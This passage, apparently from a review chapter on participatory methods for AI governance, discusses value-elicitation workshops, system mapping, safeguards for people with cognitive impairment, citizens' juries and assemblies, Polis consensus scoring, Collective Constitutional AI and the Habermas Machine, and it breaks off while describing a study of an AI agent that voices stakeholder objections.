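Provotypes and comics are clearly better than general discussion at making people commit to details. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that four tensions emerged when people from several sectors tried to turn their high-level aspirations for open AI into concrete actions. For example, participants disagreed about whether openness should be mandatory or conditional, and whether it was a goal in itself or a means to something else. If the facilitators had stopped at the shared vision, they would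 have recorded much more agreement than there was. Participatory Boundary Negotiation also moves from imagined futures to specific permissions.

### Value cards and the TNO gameboard

Ziegfeld and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO wanted a workshop whose results were precise enough to govern an AI system's behaviour. Their test case was Aerial, an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that can suddenly get worse. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and three sensors, then gives advice. If it is too cautious, it fills up doctors' surgeries, but if it isn't cautious enough, a patient may get help too late.

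The researchers first asked a general practitioner, a practice assistant, a pharmacist and two patients about the dilemmas they faced, and used the answers to write three short scenarios. Three colleagues from the institute then discussed the scenarios for two hours. Before the discussion, each colleague spent five minutes writing down their thoughts, so that the most assertive person wouldn't set the agenda. They could also look at a list of common healthcare values.

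The participants debated whether the app should send a smoker with worse symptoms to the doctor more often than a non-smoker who looks after their health. One argued that patients have a right to keep their smoking private. Another replied that an app that ignores smoking would relieve the symptoms without addressing the cause. The researchers drew ten values from discussions like this.

They held a second workshop on three of these values: patient autonomy, patient well-being and pressure on healthcare. They used published research to divide each value into measurable "contributors", such as pain and stress for well-being, and put these on cards. A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who also has COPD each picked cards alone, then agreed on three as a group. The group placed the three on a board, leaving larger gaps where one mattered much more than the next.

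Each card had a five-point scale, and the group placed coloured chips on the points to show which advice would be acceptable at each. Green meant care at home, yellow medication and red contacting a professional. The participants then considered combinations. In an earlier pilot, for example, people had chosen medication for moderate pain, but a doctor if the patient wasn't taking their medicines. Finally, they looked for exceptions, such as a pandemic.

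Blank cards let the participants raise an objection that a fixed deck would have hidden. The researchers had provided a card for pain, but the participants said that shortness of breath was more relevant to COPD, added it and put it in their top three. They also refused to let staff shortages affect the advice, although pressure on healthcare was one of the three values they had been given.

When the cards pointed to different advice, the group decided that the most cautious advice should win. If green counts as 1, yellow as 2 and red as 3, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the scores from the three cards, the rule is

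advice = max(r₁, r₂, r₃).

Under this rule, a card can make the advice more cautious but never less. Even if the group had added a card for a patient's wish to be left alone, that card could not have changed a red result. The rule therefore favours safety over autonomy when the two conflict, although the participants presented it as just being on the safe side. The labels may have made this harder to notice, because the researchers had filed "therapy adherence" (following the prescribed treatment) under autonomy, while a patient might think autonomy includes the right to refuse treatment.

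Ziegfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't steer the second workshop towards the tensions found in the first, and that they need to test the method with more representative groups. Participants liked how concrete the board was, but each workshop had only three participants. The three-card limit also turns elicitation into prioritisation early on. A team could photograph the discarded cards and write down why people rejected them before going on to the chips.

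### System maps and separate rooms

Some conflicts arise from how organisations divide work and authority, so they are easier to see on a diagram than in a story about one user. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) uses a diagram of Avola, a program that applies written welfare rules and advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who is eligible for benefits. The researchers drew a first version, mostly from Avola's description in the city's public register of the algorithms it uses, and asked people who knew the system from different perspectives to correct it.

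Six of the study's eight participants took part in the mapping. One session had two municipal employees, and the other had two people from civil society organisations and two from the municipal ombudsman, which investigates citizens' complaints about the city. Each person worked alone for 40 minutes with a large printed map and 11 questions, then compared responses with the rest of the group.

The corrections depended heavily on where people worked. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve such systems. The civil society participants added ways to complain, and asked who had taken part in the city's risk assessments and whether these still applied to the current version. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of the two pointed out that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map, and both thought that a map couldn't convey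 the human story.

The most important conflict was about the caseworker's freedom to disagree with Avola. According to the register, caseworkers make the final decision. A civil society participant replied that it omits the conditions under which they decide, such as whether they are short of time or must justify in writing any departure from the program's advice. The researchers used the maps to trace how the city could wrongly refuse somebody benefits. The program might use out-of-date information, the caseworker might trust its advice, and staff might treat the complaint as a one-off. The ombudsman might then lack the documents to investigate.

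The city let the researchers read an unpublished assessment. The form asked how the city measured Avola's errors, and the answer was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The city therefore had no figure with which to reassure a critic, though the answer doesn't show that Avola makes many mistakes.

The researchers had to decide how the pieces fitted together when they merged the six maps into one. Things that are easy to draw, such as offices and complaint forms, are also more likely to appear on a map than things like humiliation. The researchers chose people who act on behalf of benefit claimants, so no claimants took part. The ombudsman's staff probably came closest to saying what was missing.

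Meeting groups separately can help people speak freely. A service provider may not criticise the county in front of the officials who send it clients, and patients often defer to doctors. But people who never meet can't answer one another. In the Dutch mapping sessions, the municipal staff didn't have to respond to the questions about risk assessments. In their homelessness study, Kuo and colleagues kept the groups separate but showed each participant anonymised ideas from the other two. Utterberg Modén and colleagues also took selected prototypes and video clips from one group of school staff or students to another. In both studies, however, the researchers chose what to pass on and could have unintentionally softened a criticism.

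Holding separate sessions also doesn't change who decides afterwards. Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026), in *Gradual Voluntary Participation*, interviewed ten people at a European newsroom one at a time, including its director. The interviewees judged participation in decisions about AI by whether it gave them real influence, and they saw some involvement as extra work on top of their deadlines. A reporter who expects the editor to ignore the answer has little reason to be candid, even in private. None of these researchers ran the same session both with the groups mixed and with them separated, so the case for separation rests on common sense and on how different the groups' contributions were.

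### Safety and autonomy for people with cognitive impairment

Older people with dementia and similar conditions use chatbots and other AI tools to ask about symptoms, manage their health and for company. A fluent wrong answer could do them serious harm, so designers may restrict what the AI can do or involve a carer. In *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how these safeguards affect people's part in their own decisions.

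Their study covered 45 people aged 60 or over with a diagnosis of cognitive impairment. About half used assistants that answer medical questions, 28 used health management apps, 15 used conversational tools for training memory or attention, and 12 used companion chatbots. The interviews lasted 35 to 55 minutes. The researchers first asked people which systems they had come across and when they used them, then asked for details. They used simple language, took one step at a time and repeated answers back to confirm them.

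The researchers identified five kinds of safeguard or support:

- limits on what the AI can do
- human oversight
- features that keep the person thinking for themselves
- rules about the relationship between the person and the AI
- ways to show and control risks

Some of these help people understand and reason about a decision, which Meng and colleagues call enablement. Others protect people by restricting the AI or moving the decision to someone else.

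Safeguards that people with severe impairment needed could limit what people with mild impairment did and make them feel less autonomous. For example, a chatbot that answered every question about medicines with "Please ask your daughter" could save the life of someone who forgets that they have already taken a dose. But someone who only wants to know whether to take a tablet with food would have to ask permission to manage their own health. Meng and colleagues cite the idea of "dignity of risk", which holds that people with cognitive disabilities should keep the chance to make choices and take reasonable risks.

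The most troubling finding is that the conflict became harder to see as impairment got worse. Meng and colleagues argue that it persists, but people become less able to notice a restriction, describe it or resist it. In many cases, a system seemed safer or easier to use because the person was doing less or expecting less, or because a carer had taken over the mental work. Complaint counts would therefore mislead a company about its safeguards, because the people least able to complain would appear to be the best protected.

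How the researchers collected the evidence makes this finding harder to interpret. The breakdown below follows from the numbers they give.

| Impairment | People in the study | Spoke for themselves | A doctor or relative spoke for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Severe | 11 | 0 | 11 |

Nobody with severe impairment gave their own account. The conflict may have faded because these people no longer noticed the restrictions, or because their doctors and relatives didn't notice, or didn't mention, that they minded. Half of the 14 people who spoke for them were doctors, who may see protection as part of their job. Meng and colleagues say they used these interviews to learn about visible patterns of use and the carers' own understanding, not as a substitute for what the person felt. The study is therefore strong evidence that mildly impaired people can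 experience protection as a restriction, but weaker evidence about what severely impaired people want.

Meng and colleagues recommend designs that change with a person's condition. This is sensible, but it creates another conflict, over who decides that somebody has gone from "mild" to "moderate" and should lose access to a feature. While people's impairment is still mild, a team could ask which protections they would accept later and what should trigger those protections. The team could also watch for nonverbal refusals, such as repeatedly switching a device off.

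In work on protection, other people often speak for the group being protected. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes a two-day workshop on teenagers and human-like AI that brought together companies, child-safety and youth organisations, and academics. A speaker covered young people's views and rights. Such a group may know a lot about the dangers, but a 15-year-old is better placed to say which safeguards would make them switch to another app.

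Interviewing both sides of a relationship is a better check for conflicting demands than interviewing one. *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (Li, Katsuragawa and Wallace, 2026) describes a planned ten-day study of pairs, each made up of an older adult and their adult child. The study will test AI-generated sketches that let children watch over a parent but show less than video from existing cameras and monitors. Phone prompts will ask participants what they are doing and whether they would share or want to receive a particular sketch. Comparing the answers should show how much the generations disagree, and follow-up interviews should help to explain why. The researchers have not published results. Pairs who live closely together may also answer more cautiously if each person expects the other to find out what they said.

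### Recording a child's emergency treatment

Some hospitals now record the resuscitation of children so that AI systems can document the treatment and assess the team. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) examines whose interests these recordings serve. It is a position paper based on earlier research and the authors' work in paediatric emergency care, so it reports no new interviews.

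Studies of video in medical care show conflicts within groups as well as between them. Some parents find live video of their child's treatment reassuring, but it can also cause anxiety or make them relive the event. Clinicians see the value of reviewing a recording, but fear being judged later for a decision they made in seconds. In one survey, about half of physicians opposed recording their encounters with patients because they feared lawsuits. Hospitals may want the same footage for medical records, training and developing new algorithms. The child can't take part in the discussion, and may learn when older that the footage exists.

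Professional carers face a similar conflict in people's homes. *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), a study of AI-based care systems, found that camera data can both protect carers and expose them to surveillance. A carer falsely accused of neglect may be glad of the recording but resent being filmed the rest of the time.

A camera also changes what people do. De Masi and colleagues cite research that counted 3.75 hand hygiene events an hour when clinicians knew someone was observing them, and 1.48 when nobody was observing. The same problem affects research on stakeholders' views. For example, a nurse may be less frank about being recorded at work if the interviewer works for the hospital and is recording her.

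Distressed parents can't weigh up five possible uses of a video while doctors are trying to save their child, so De Masi and colleagues propose that the hospital start recording on its own authority and contact the family within 48 hours. An online form would explain each use separately and let the family allow or refuse it. The most restrictive settings would apply until the family decided, and they could change their minds later.

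This would also be a good elicitation method, because a parent might allow the team to learn from the recording but refuse to let a company train software on it, and a single signature would hide the difference. But nobody has tested the proposal, and 48 hours may be far too soon for a family whose child has died or is still in intensive care. The hospital would also need a rule for footage that a mother allows and a nurse refuses. Consent can be even harder to establish for people with dementia. *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (2026) points out that sensors in a room can monitor people without their wearing a device, which raises the risk of collecting data without consent.

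### An over-researched neighbourhood

Lombardijen is a neighbourhood in the south of Rotterdam where recorded crime is stable but residents feel much less safe than they did in 2018. Researchers have also studied it heavily. *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced* (van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that residents described studies whose results they never saw and problems the city hadn't fixed. Local contacts warned the team that people would refuse if it began by asking for data.

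The researchers therefore started by helping out. Over about 18 months, they picked up litter, walked with the neighbourhood watch, baked cakes and went to meetings. Then they held two workshops, with 12 and 18 residents and students, and a later session with 24 decision-makers from organisations such as the city and housing corporations. Participants sent in photographs of what they liked and disliked about the area, an approach called photovoice. Looking at a photograph is easier than making a speech, and residents felt the photographs gave them proof when officials dismissed a complaint. The groups then used ChatGPT to make pictures of an ideal Lombardijen. Many of these looked like American suburbs, which led to a useful discussion of training data.

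Cameras were a source of conflict. Some residents had expected public cameras to bring a quick response, and were disappointed to learn that nobody watches the footage live and that it can't be used to punish every kind of nuisance. Some residents and housing corporations were uncomfortable with "smart" doorbells, many of which film the street in breach of data protection law. But the police regularly ask for the footage, and one local contact described a crime it had helped solve. A doorbell that makes one household feel safer can make the neighbours feel watched, and those who object get little support when the police rely on the recordings.

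In interviews about AI-powered cameras, many residents said that they could form a stronger ethical view but didn't bother, because they expected the technology to arrive whatever they thought. A survey might have recorded these people as neutral. A person can have an objection but see no point in working it out, which is a different problem from being unable to express it.

Nearly everyone who agreed to be interviewed had come from the workshops, the litter group or the neighbourhood watch, and residents kept returning to events. This supports van Iersel and colleagues' view that helping residents first builds trust, although they had no comparison neighbourhood. It also means the researchers mostly heard from active residents. Neighbourhood watch members may be more in favour of cameras than the teenagers they watch are. Some of the contacts who introduced the researchers also worked for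 the city.

Van Iersel and colleagues report that no policy changed as a result of their project. One resident predicted "another report that ends up in a drawer at city hall" and thought the researchers' salaries would be better spent on the neighbourhood. Another left a session early, saying, "you are paid for this time, but I am not". The researchers concluded that they should have paid people, and that payment should be a basic condition of such work. They tried to avoid wasting residents' time again by sharing what they had learned with the next research teams.

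Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025), in *REConnect*, also argue for building trust before collecting requirements. They draw on 26 software projects with communities in Nepal and Canada, including a shelter-finding tool for homeless women, and four community representatives confirmed that the conclusions matched their experience. But the projects all came from the authors' own university programme, so they can't show how the same communities would have responded to a quicker approach. Their warning about automated elicitation is easier to accept, because software that collects demands from app reviews and online forums will miss people who don't post there, and it can't detect that a whole neighbourhood has stopped answering questions.

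## Deliberation and large online dialogues

People answering surveys or interview questions usually rely on what they already know about a system, which may be very little. Deliberation gives participants evidence and time to hear each other's reasons before they judge. It can reveal conflicts that people notice only once they understand the options, but it takes days and seldom involves more than a few dozen people. Online platforms such as Polis can include thousands, though they replace most of the discussion with votes on short statements. Organisers usually want results that most participants can support, so a designer who sees only those results may never learn what people disagreed about.

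### How citizens' juries and assemblies work

A citizens' jury is a small group of lay people who study a policy question before answering it. A citizens' assembly is similar but usually larger. Organisers typically write to randomly chosen addresses, then draw members at random from those who reply, adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. Members hear and question expert witnesses, talk in small groups with a facilitator, then vote on options or on recommendations they have written. Organisers usually pay members, since otherwise few people with children or hourly wages could come.

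Random selection makes it hard for a lobby group to fill a jury with its supporters, but it doesn't guarantee that the jury will include the people most affected. A random draw of 40 adults to discuss the dementia tracker might include several people who have looked after a parent and nobody who would wear the bracelet. The German tracking jury had no members with dementia. A jury can show what the public thinks after studying the issue, but the team still has to interview the wearers.

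### Accuracy against explanation in two UK juries

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two five-day juries, each with 18 members, that met in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. They considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. The organisers advertised on a job website and a volunteering website, and chose jurors from 451 applicants to roughly match the English population and its views on automated decisions. An independent panel checked the materials for bias towards either answer.

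The jurors compared three imaginary systems for four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, selecting job applicants, and assessing offenders. After discussing each system's advantages and disadvantages, they voted anonymously. The table shows how many of the 36 jurors chose each system.

| System | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
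| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

A large majority of jurors chose accuracy over explanation in both medical uses, but most wouldn't do so for recruitment or criminal justice. A survey with one general question about how much explanations matter would have produced a figure that was wrong for at least some of these uses.

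The jurors' reasons are more useful to a designer than the totals. On kidney transplants, they thought a patient mainly needs to know that there is a match. On hiring, they doubted that there is one best candidate, so accuracy mattered less to them. They also wanted rejected applicants to learn how to do better next time. An employer might meet that demand by telling applicants which requirements they didn't meet, without explaining the whole model. In criminal justice, many wanted an explanation that an officer and an offender could discuss, but one juror preferred the unexplained system because it would remove individual officers' bias.

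The two juries heard the same evidence but disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one. A company that had paid for only one jury would not have known how much the answer depended on who the jurors were.

The contrast between medical and other uses is much larger and appeared in both juries, but the witnesses may have contributed to it. For the medical uses, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For the others, they heard from recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, but not from any rejected applicants or offenders. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They also set the accuracy levels themselves to give jurors a clear choice, so nobody could vote for a system that was both accurate and easy to explain. The Swedish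 employment agency had such an option, and the researchers accept that simple models sometimes do as well as complex ones.

### The Snohomish County assembly

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State held an assembly on how its government should use AI, after journalists reported that local officials were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. Civic Genius, the non-profit that ran the assembly, posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* puts the assembly at 40 residents. According to Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, 32 attended on the first day and 29 worked on the final recommendations. Each member received $500 for three weekends.

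The members first heard from specialists in technology, law and government, and reviewed a list of AI tools the county already used. On the second weekend they acted out scenes, including one in which a caller having a heart attack tries to get help from an obtuse AI phone operator. They then stuck draft proposals on the walls for others to comment on, which brought out precise disagreements. One group wanted the county to drop any system with an error rate above 15 per cent, while others wanted a limit nearer 5 per cent. Members also disagreed over whether staff should disclose when AI had helped with an email or not use it for emails at all.

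Sanford (2026) reports in *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* that a proposal needed 80 per cent of the votes to pass, and that 35 of more than 50 did. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes several dozen rejected proposals that won between 50 and 80 per cent and went into the final report under the label "broad support". Neither news report mentions what happened to any that won less than half.

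One proposal that fell short was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or type of job. It got 79 per cent, which is 23 votes if all 29 members voted, one short of the number needed. This near miss is more useful for finding conflicts than the only unanimous proposal, which was roughly that the county should use AI only when it is the best solution to a problem. People who disagree completely about replacing staff can all vote for that, because it doesn't settle who judges what is best.

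The assembly's remit also kept some conflicts out of the vote. Jessica Rhodes, a member who worried about data centres' environmental effects, complained that facilitators kept steering people back to the set question. She and a few others wrote a list of environmental proposals in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to attach it to the report as an appendix. Civic Genius's director replied that the facilitators had to protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls. That is a reasonable defence, but the disagreement reached the report only because some members did extra unpaid work. Another member had hoped to stop the county's use of AI altogether but came to see this as "completely not an option". The evidence may have persuaded her, or the set question may have assumed that the county would use AI.

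The members also never heard from county employees, whom the county executive kept away to protect the assembly's independence. This removed a possible source of pressure but excluded the people whose jobs the 79 per cent proposal concerned. The county council formally recognised the assembly's work in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Jared Mead, a council member who supported the project, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt every recommendation but that he would be disappointed if it set them aside.

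### How Polis maps opinions

Polis is a free online platform that lets participants write the survey as they take it. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) explains how it works. An organiser posts an open question and usually a few opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time, vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass", and can add short statements for others to vote on. They can't reply to one another, which prevents long quarrels but also means nobody has to answer an objection. Polis is therefore closer to an open-ended survey than to deliberation, unless organisers combine it with meetings.

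The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If a person hasn't seen a statement, the software fills the gap with that statement's average vote, and it drops people who have voted fewer than seven times. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which the votes vary most, then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map where people who vote alike appear near each other. A clustering method divides the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates people most cleanly.

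These groups come entirely from the votes, so carers and wearers who vote the same way will be in the same group. This can reveal that the conflict isn't where the company expected. But a small set of wearers who mostly agree with a large group of carers may also be placed in that group, which would hide their one serious objection.

To find common ground, Polis calculates a group consensus score for each statement. For each group g, let A be the number of people who agreed with the statement and V the number who voted on it, including those who passed. The software estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees as

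P(g) = (A + 1) / (V + 2),

and multiplies the results for all the groups:

score = P(1) × P(2) × … × P(n).

The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from having too much influence. With no votes, the estimate is one half, and a single agreement raises it only to two thirds. Because the groups' estimates are multiplied, one hostile group can pull the score down however large the other groups are. Scores from conversations with different numbers of groups also aren't directly comparable. If 90 per cent of every group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups but only 0.59 with five.

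Suppose the tracker company runs a Polis conversation that produces two groups, A with 98 people and B with 48, and everyone votes on the five statements below. Votes are listed as agree, disagree, pass. The last column is group A's estimated chance of agreeing divided by group B's.

| Statement | Group A | Group B | Consensus score | A's agreement ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearers should know who has checked the map | 89, 5, 4 | 44, 2, 2 | 0.90 × 0.90 = **0.81** | 1 |
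| Families should always see where the wearer is | 94, 2, 2 | 4, 42, 2 | 0.95 × 0.10 = **0.095** | 9.5 |
| The bracelet should use an open data format | 29, 5, 64 | 14, 2, 32 | 0.30 × 0.30 = **0.09** | 1 |
| The company may sell location data | 1, 97, 0 | 0, 48, 0 | 0.02 × 0.02 = **0.0004** | 1 |
| A doctor should decide when tracking starts | 49, 49, 0 | 24, 24, 0 | 0.50 × 0.50 = **0.25** | 1 |

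The score works as intended for the statement about checking the map, which both groups support. It also prevents group A from winning just because it has more people. In a simple vote, 67 per cent of people would have approved of families always seeing the wearer's location, although group B overwhelmingly rejects the idea.

A company looking for conflicts has to check the low-scoring statements, but a low score can mean several things. The statements about constant location and data formats have almost the same score, yet the first divides the groups and the second mostly leaves people unsure. The statement about selling location data scores lowest because the groups agree almost perfectly in rejecting it, and the score counts only agreement with a statement. A company that read only the highest-scoring statements would miss both this shared refusal and the conflict over constant location.

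Polis has a separate measure for finding statements that divide people. It compares how likely a group is to cast a particular vote with how likely everyone else is to cast it, as in the last column, and combines the result with a test of whether the difference could be due to chance. According to *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), the platform can identify both the comments that best distinguish the groups and those they agree on. For the tracker, this measure picks out the statement about constant location.

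The measure would still miss the dispute about doctors, which divides both groups evenly. This can easily happen because a two-dimensional map leaves out much of the variation in votes. In a 2015 conversation about whether Uber should operate in Taiwan, the map captured only about 28 per cent of it. The groups were for and against Uber, so a disagreement unrelated to Uber's merits could have divided both. A team should therefore also look for statements with many votes on each side, regardless of how each group voted.

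The Taiwanese conversation also shows how much depends on wording. After moderation, it had 1,238 participants and 98 statements. People opposed to Uber tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they accepted that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed over whether Uber was sufficiently regulated, yet both wanted fair regulation and compulsory insurance. Small and colleagues see this as a strength of letting people write their own statements, and it did give the government results it could use. But "fair regulation" attracted support partly because it doesn't specify what is fair. Polis's developers also admit that it is poor at ranking priorities. Like a ranking survey, it doesn't record how strongly people feel.

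### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. Anthropic already trained its models with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to compare possible answers. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they replaced this list with one from the public.

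The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had neither discussed generative AI nor read about it, because pilot tests without this filter had produced a lot of spam. The filter probably improved the statements, but it excluded people who may be affected by AI even if they know little about it. The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant.

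One of the statements the researchers removed as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity. They removed it because the model had no way to report anyone. But this demand about surveillance would probably have conflicted with a principle on the final list, that the AI should invade privacy as little as possible. A team that wants to know what people fear or expect should keep such a statement, even if it can't build the feature.

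Polis found two opinion groups. Huang and colleagues give their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants. To choose principles, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, then took the public statements with the highest consensus scores until they also had 95, so that the two constitutions would be comparable. The resulting cutoff was a score of about 0.723, or roughly 85 per cent agreement in each group.

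This is a demanding test. A statement backed by 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one would have had the support of about 86 per cent of all participants, but the researchers would have left it out because its score would have been 0.665. They had deliberately included some contentious opening statements, among them one that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Anthropic's 2023 announcement gives this pair as an example of conflicting statements that the company left out for lack of consensus. The pair is close to the conflict between protection and empowerment, and the final constitution does not reflect it.

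*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises the process as a kind of majority rule. The score addresses part of this criticism, because the smaller group could keep out a principle that the larger one wanted. But the smaller group couldn't get its own principles in. A statement backed by 95 per cent of the smaller group and 20 per cent of the larger would have scored 0.19. Each group had something like a veto, and any demand that either group vetoed was dropped.

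Even popular principles can conflict. Under the public constitution, the model should invade privacy as little as possible, but it should also not let a human come to harm through inaction. These principles can conflict when someone asks a chatbot to help find a relative who has left home and doesn't want to be found. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they added each principle independently and left such trade-offs to the model, and that choosing between principles will need much more human input. The participants could have supplied some of that input if the researchers had shown them cases in which two of their favourite principles required different answers.

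The researchers did measure disagreement as well. For each statement, they calculated a polarisation index:

index = 1 − |agreements − disagreements| / all votes.

The index ranges from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for an even split. It doesn't depend on the opinion groups, so it would reveal the tracker dispute about doctors, which scores 1. Passes can inflate the index, so the researchers also calculated a version multiplied by the share of votes that weren't passes. This lowers the score for the statement about data formats from about 0.75 to 0.26. The median for the real statements was 0.25 before the adjustment, and Huang and colleagues conclude that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave. They did mostly agree on the statements they voted on, but many of those were as general as "AI should be respectful". People might have disagreed much more over whether a respectful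 chatbot should correct a grieving user's mistake.

The researchers then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. These results show that a company can train a usable model on principles from the public, but Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model follows each principle. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had yet to investigate this.

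Later exercises gave the public different tasks. In *Chain of Alignment* (2024), the public sets broad objectives and experts write detailed rules to meet them. This spares lay people from drafting technical instructions, but it may leave the hardest conflicts to the experts, because those conflicts often appear only in the details. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers to contentious requests. It then compared their judgements with its own written rules and changed some rules where the two differed. People commit themselves more when they judge specific answers than when they endorse a slogan. OpenAI treated mismatches as a reason to look closer, but it still decided which ones to act on.

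### The Habermas Machine

Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind have tried using AI to write a statement that a divided group can accept. They described the system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through fair and reasoned discussion.

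In the experiments, small groups of people in the UK considered public policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model drafted several group statements from these opinions, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings and showed the group the top drafts. The members then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced revised statements for a final vote. The members were present and could correct the system's predictions of their preferences, unlike the absent people whom the simulated participants in the next section represent.

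More than 5,000 people took part overall. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, but the mediators were other participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional facilitator. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Groups were less divided after the process. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

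Although the machine looks for broad approval, Tessler and colleagues compared the texts and found that successful statements included dissenters' points while still following the majority's position. This is good evidence that the machine doesn't just repeat the majority's opinion. The round of criticism also gave dissenters a second chance to object, this time to a specific draft. But a statement can include an objection without changing what it recommends. Suppose a group of carers and wearers accepts this sentence: "Families should see the wearer's location in an emergency, while respecting the wearer's wish for privacy." It mentions the wearers' concern but doesn't define an emergency, so carers could still count every late return from the shop as one.

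The participants also never talked to one another, and the Habermas Machine didn't check whether their opinions were based on facts. A jury member can ask a carer what counts as an emergency and see her hesitate, but the machine works only from what people typed.

### Whether tools built for agreement hide conflict

Supporters of the agonistic approach, who want design to keep lasting disagreements visible, have reason to be suspicious of these methods. Anthropic trained its model on the statements that both groups liked, and the Habermas Machine ends with one text for everybody. In Snohomish County, formal recommendations needed the support of at least four in five members. A designer who sees only these results will think the public agrees about nearly everything, and may build a system around the vague sentences that made agreement possible.

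The records behind the results preserve much more of the disagreement. Polis keeps the votes on every statement, including statements that divide the groups, and Huang and colleagues published their data. The Snohomish report includes the proposals that missed the threshold. The UK jurors gave written reasons for their votes, and the Habermas Machine collects a private opinion and a criticism from each person before anyone compromises. In these projects, most of the known disagreement was lost when somebody chose what to pass on, so whoever commissions such an exercise can recover much of it by asking for the low-scoring statements, the votes by group and the minority's reasons.

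Asking for the records won't recover everything. Huang's team removed some statements as irrelevant, and the Snohomish facilitators discouraged discussion outside the remit. Participants may also soften their objections before submitting them if they know that only popular proposals survive, and no archive will contain the original versions. None of these projects compared a group asked to find agreement with a similar group asked to find its sharpest disagreements, so nobody knows how often this happens.

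Looking for agreement first can also help. Once carers and wearers find that they both want to know who checks the map and both reject selling the data, they can spend their time discussing the live map instead. In Taiwan, the shared demand for insurance narrowed the dispute over Uber in the same way. For the tracker, the company could run Polis for a few weeks, then bring members of both groups together to discuss the statement about constant location, with a wearer's advocate in the room and "no tracking" among the options. The discussion would need a facilitator who doesn't mind if they leave without agreeing.

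## Experiments with AI that voices objections

Bringing opponents together takes weeks, but a designer can use a language model to generate objections in seconds from the viewpoint of a wearer, a neighbour or a trade union. People asked to play devil's advocate often argue weakly for views they don't hold and may make themselves unpopular, and using a model avoids both problems. Few controlled studies have tested whether such objections help, and the two described here are small.

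### Design students and a confrontational agent

In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a city website where residents report potholes, graffiti and dumped rubbish. The site has to serve residents, community organisations and the staff who deal with the reports. Each student sketched ideas for 20 to 30 minutes, spent 15 minutes on one of three activities, and then spent another 15 to 25 minutes adding, editing or deleting ideas.

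The researchers randomly assigned 15 students to each of three activities. One group reviewed their work unaided and talked about their thoughts. Another read steps for thinking through conflicts between stakeholders. The third group used an AI agent whose instructions contained much the same steps, so comparing the second and third groups should show what interacting with the agent adds.

The agent ran on GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. It took in the student's notes, sketches and spoken comments, then posted four objections on a digital whiteboard, each on behalf of a specific group. Following the agonistic approach, it was instructed to be confrontational and not to suggest fixes. Students labelled the objections "useful", "not useful" or with a label of their own. They could also mark which decisions they considered settled and where they wanted to be challenged further, and the agent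 then produced four more objections. The students knew that an AI had invented the objections.

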